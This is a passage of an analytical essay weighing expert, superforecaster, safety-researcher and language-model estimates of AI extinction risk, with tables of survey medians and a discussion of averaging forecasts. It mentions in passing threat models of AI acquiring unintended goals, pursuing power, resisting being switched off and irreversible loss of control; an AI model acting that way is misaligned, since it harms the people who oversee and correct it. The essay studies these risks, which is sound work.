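Assuming companies and governments take no new precautions, the mean estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21%). With cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%.

These figures can't be compared with the survey results above or with the XPT. A catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The XPT's threshold was about 800 million deaths. The estimates for environmental harm and inequality in the Delphi study stayed above 10% even with precautions, and presumably few people were imagining extinction when they rated those risks. The nearest comparison is LEAP's question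 about a disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion.

The 24 risks can't be added up to get a total because the categories overlap. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining them. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study, some through a public sign-up form, may be more worried than other experts. The study is good evidence that specialists expect serious harm soon, but it does not estimate the probability of extinction.

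### Named researchers in September 2026

Some safety researchers have given figures for extinction itself. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). This is a much stronger claim than a 10% answer to the summit question, because it excludes disempowerment and covers only ten years.

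Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high". His estimate comes from a set of video testimonials by current and former laboratory staff, reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios also lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may not mean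 extinction.

These people chose to speak, so their statements can't show how common their views are among safety researchers. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected the videos for a project by people who wanted to share their worries with the public. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to record a video, and a newspaper has little reason to report that estimate. The statements do show that some senior people mean literal extinction when they give a number above 10%.

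### Does studying the arguments make people better judges?

The best reason to give safety researchers' estimates extra weight is that they have spent years on a question that most ESPAI respondents answered in minutes. They have studied whether an AI system can acquire unintended goals, and whether its developers would notice and could still switch it off.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, found that general ability was no substitute for this kind of study. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that advanced AI will kill everyone. Gowers mainly argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that his objections were "layer-1 arguments", the ones that occur to people first and that specialists answered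 long ago. After reading further, he was still far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk. His experience is a good reason to distrust quick dismissals, but it doesn't show that careful study leads to an estimate of 25%.

People who have studied the arguments for years agree less than one might expect. Summit attendees gave answers from 5% to 95%. In the 2020 survey, researchers disagreed about which scenarios were likely, and the median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

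In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for a link between how well people know the arguments about AI risk and how concerned they are. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Of these, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others.

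Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, who both knew the terms and were worried, and they may have produced part of the correlation.

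The survey also included a small experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of advanced technology. Participants' views barely changed, whichever text they read. Five minutes of reading teaches far less than years of study, but FRI's sceptics hardly changed their estimates even after about 80 hours of work. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of low estimates, theirs should have risen.

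Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that take over AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often expected major obstacles and doubted that progress would become explosive.

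The interviewees offered several explanations. People at the companies had watched earlier objections fail, and their managers encouraged them to discuss the subject. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one interviewee thought that raising these ideas in a university meant being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. Field and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random or ask them for a probability of extinction. Still, both sides understood the technology, so technical knowledge can't explain their disagreement. First-hand experience, workplace culture and the choice of employer would all contribute to the same difference in views, and 25 interviews can't separate their effects.

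### Selection by prior belief

The usual objection to safety researchers' estimates is that people enter the field because they already think the risk is high. Suppose 1,000 people look into the arguments and each makes an honest but error-prone estimate. If only the 100 with the highest estimates go to work on AI safety, their median estimate will be high even if the true risk is low.

There are signs that this happens. The blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. The organisers of the 2026 summit say their sample probably leans towards people who had already decided these risks deserve dedicated attention. One critic went further and complained that invitations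 depended partly on agreement with a particular set of ideas.

Defenders of the group reply that selection explains its high average but doesn't show that its arguments are wrong. A sound argument can draw people into the field just as a bad one can. If the danger is real and some people are better at spotting early signs of it, they will be among the first to join. Joining also doesn't seem to stop people from changing their minds. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of the best-known scenario, in which a single superintelligent system takes over the world, since their first year in the field, although some may have done so only because they came to think another disaster would happen first.

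Self-selection also affects people who dismiss the risk. Hardly anyone spends years studying a danger they consider imaginary, so few sceptics know the arguments in detail. A forecaster who comes to believe the risk is 20% may also leave general forecasting for AI safety, which would lower the average among those who remain.

The best people to ask would be those who had studied the arguments thoroughly for some reason other than worry, but no survey has found such a group. The closest may be the ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, since AI Impacts invited them for their publications rather than their views on risk. Their median was 9%, compared with 5% for all respondents, but worry may have led some of them to the subject, so selection could explain part of that difference too.

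## Testing the reasons to trust one group over another

### How much the wording explains

ESPAI's 5% is about 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but ESPAI's question covered more outcomes and had no deadline.

| Respondents | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | "Extremely bad" effect on humanity | None | HLMI exists | 5% |
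| AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | None | 5% |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 100 years | None | 5% |
| Superforecasters (XPT) | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| AI experts (XPT) | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters (XPT follow-up) | After the XPT | Extinction | 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 3% |
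| AI experts (XPT follow-up) | After the XPT | Extinction | 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 7% |
| Safety researchers | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | None | 10% |
| Existential security summit | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | 25% |

Superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question in the XPT and still differed about eightfold, so wording can't be the whole explanation. But it may explain more than that comparison suggests. Ordinary AI researchers are less involved with existential risk than the XPT's AI experts, and might well have given an answer below 3% to that question. The superforecasters' own median also rose to 3% under conditions closer to ESPAI's.

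The true gap could be much smaller or much larger than eightfold. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median. These intervals give a rough range for how far each median could have moved by chance, depending on who took part.

Experts on nuclear and biological risks answered the same question about AI, though they had no special knowledge of it. Their median was 2%, five times the superforecasters' and close to the AI experts'. Their interval of 1% to 4% lies entirely above the superforecasters' interval. Understanding of the technology is therefore probably not the main reason experts gave higher odds than superforecasters.

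No survey has asked a large sample of AI safety researchers the XPT question. The closest group is the XPT's 15 specialists in general existential risk, whose median was 4.75%. That is well below the 10% to 30% in surveys of safety researchers, which suggests that the broader outcomes in those surveys raised the answers. But with so few specialists, the interval runs from 1.9% to 14%, and not all of them worked on AI.

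### Forecasts that have come due

The case for superforecasters rests on their record, so one test is whether they were also right about AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

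On AI alone, the experts did better. These are the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
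| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. All four results depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that would have missed all of them. Together they are therefore little more evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by between two and four to one. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the experts' probabilities to the superforecasters' would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

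The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which helped them only on AI, so the AI results don't prove that experts are generally better forecasters.

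Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen. Predicting that nothing dramatic will happen usually scores well, but it does not help identify the rare cases in which something does.

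The most direct test is whether people who forecast the near future more accurately gave higher or lower odds of disaster. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This makes the argument that we should believe superforecasters about 2100 because they are good at forecasting 2025 much weaker, but it doesn't support the higher estimates either.

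More results will arrive in 2030, including the answer to an XPT question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. But humanity's survival would be weak evidence about which extinction estimate was better. If humanity reaches 2100, that would favour an estimate of 0.38% over one of 3% by only 0.9962 to 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1.

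### How well AI researchers predict AI

ESPAI's respondents have a weaker track record to cite, because most of their forecasts are for distant dates, but the surveys do show how stable their answers are. In 2016 their combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of being feasible by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2060. The 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT, moved it 13 years earlier, to 2047. The close agreement between the first two surveys was therefore not good evidence that their dates were accurate. For the same reason, the steady 5% for an extremely bad outcome may not be accurate just because it has stayed the same.

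The answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. ESPAI asked some people when machines could do every task, which it calls HLMI, and others when machines could do every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, but in 2023 they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. The occupation question followed several others about particular jobs, and only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but neither difference seems enough to explain 69 years.

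The format of the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI reached a given probability, and the rest gave its probability within a given number of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. In the first format, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. In the second, the median probability was 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. Adamczewski combined all the formats and both versions of the question, and got a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, 26 years later than the HLMI figure that most reports quote.

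Grace and colleagues accept that such large effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts. These effects should also make us more doubtful about the extinction estimates, because researchers get regular feedback on how fast AI is improving but none on how likely it is to cause extinction.

Some milestones have also arrived much earlier than respondents expected. In 2023 they expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, so no earlier than the 2040s. Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports. It is one of seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute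 chose for the prize in 2000, of which people had solved only one. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines of computer code, which independent mathematicians checked with several programs.

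LEAP's experts had come closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Superforecasters on the panel mostly agreed with the experts across LEAP's questions, though they tended to expect slightly less progress.

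A 60% forecast is consistent with the event happening, and most of these experts put the chance above 50%. But they were probably surprised by how soon it happened. A 60% chance over 15 years is only about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant, and AI helped to solve two of the problems within about a year of the paper's release.

AI researchers have predicted some advances too late and others probably too early. Respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that ESPAI asked about in 2016. This record makes it hard to know how to correct their 5% estimate of extinction risk.

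AI safety researchers have no comparable record as a group, because nobody has scored a representative sample of them on questions with known answers. Some were early to expect fast progress. In a 2022 forecast cited by Grace and colleagues, Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, gave 2040 as her median date for transformative AI. ESPAI's date for HLMI that year was 2060. Cotra's forecast looks better today, but we don't yet know whether it is right, and one person picked out after the fact is weak evidence about a whole field.

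### From underestimating AI to underestimating its danger

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Concluding from this that they also underestimate the risk of extinction requires assuming that AI is more likely to kill everyone if it is more capable or arrives sooner.

If we ignore the chance that weaker AI causes extinction, the risk is the probability that AGI arrives in time multiplied by the probability that it then causes extinction. Better-than-expected benchmark scores are evidence about the first probability. Suppose Bob thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it does, a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. His estimate of the risk is 0.4%. Becoming certain that AGI will arrive by 2070 would raise his estimate to 1%, but no higher. The median superforecaster also gave 1% when assuming AGI by 2070. Anyone arguing for 3% or 10% has to show that superforecasters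 are wrong about what AGI would do, and a mathematics score is not much evidence about that.

One reason to accept the further premise is that faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control AI systems. Another is that a more capable system would be harder to stop if it pursued the wrong goals. But capable AI might also help with safety research, and ability doesn't imply a desire for power. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median rating was below an even chance.

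AI researchers don't seem to link the speed of AI progress closely to its danger. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but their answers to the general question about extinction or disempowerment hardly changed. The sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration likewise expected impressive mathematical results to make little difference to their estimates.

I think the strongest link is less direct. Superforecasters gave low odds to both rapid AI progress and extinction, partly because they assumed that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption led them badly wrong on AI benchmarks, so it deserves somewhat less trust in arguments about AI risk. But it also helped them forecast hydrogen and carbon capture more accurately than the experts did. The failure on AI benchmarks is a reason to take a wider range of estimates seriously, but moving all the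 way to the higher ones would require a separate argument about how AI behaves.

### Do thousands of forecasts amount to thousands of opinions?

ESPAI's sample is much larger than the XPT's, but a larger sample helps only when people make different mistakes. A recent study of AI models is an extreme example of how little a large sample can add. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment, word for word. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question.

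Kauk concludes that the 10% result plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train the models to answer sensitive questions, and doesn't treat it as 241 independent judgments. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include ESPAI's published results, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. More time to reason barely changed the estimates, as one would expect if the models were mostly recalling a familiar figure.

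That explanation fits less well with the higher answers from more expensive models, which tend to be more capable. Answers rose from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models' answers reflect information about their own abilities, but price is a rough measure of capability, and the study can't separate that possibility from differences in training.

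Human groups share sources too. AI safety researchers learn many of the same arguments from a fairly small literature, and some probably answered more than one survey of the field. XPT superforecasters worked in teams and read each other's reasons. ESPAI respondents answered alone, and their answers varied too widely for them all to have copied one number. But few had thought much about the subject, and many of the rest probably relied on what they had read or heard from colleagues. Those who took part in 2023 could have seen the 2022 results in the news.

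If the errors of every pair of forecasters have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* forecasts is only as good as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, ESPAI's 1,321 answers are equivalent to about ten independent forecasts, and the XPT's 88 superforecasters to about nine. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of extinction, and it surely differs between groups. Still, unless it is very close to zero, ESPAI's larger sample gives it almost no advantage.

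### What happens when we average the groups

If there is no good reason to prefer one group, the natural response is to combine their forecasts. This works well on ordinary questions. In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, because people's separate mistakes partly cancelled out. Combining forecasts makes sense only when they answer the same question, so the best ones to combine are the XPT's 0.38% and 3%.

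The simple average is (0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.69%. This is the right answer for someone who thinks one of the two groups has the correct probability but has no idea which. The average depends little on how low the lower estimate is. If the superforecasters had said 0.038%, a tenth of their actual figure, the average would still be about 1.52%.

The geometric mean of the odds gives small probabilities more weight. A probability of 0.38% is odds of 0.0038 / 0.9962, or about 0.00381, and 3% is odds of 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.0309. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.0109, which is a probability of about 1.07%. This method gives the tenfold difference between 0.1% and 1% the same weight as the one between 1% and 10%. Adamczewski points out that it is advisable only if we can take extreme forecasts at face value, and that we might instead suspect the people who make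 them of overconfidence.

The method also fails when anyone answers zero, because a single zero makes the combined probability zero. A quarter of ESPAI's respondents answered zero in 2022. One could replace each zero with a small number, but the result would depend heavily on whether that number was 0.1% or 0.001%.

Both methods give the two groups equal weight, but people who disagree about whom to trust would choose different weights. Someone who trusts superforecasters three times as much as AI experts would get a weighted average of about 1.04%, or 0.64% using the odds.

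Neither method can remove an error that both groups share. If both estimates are ten times too high or too low, so is their average. Both groups' odds were too low for the mathematical olympiad result, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The average of the two, about 5.5%, is worse than the experts' forecast alone.
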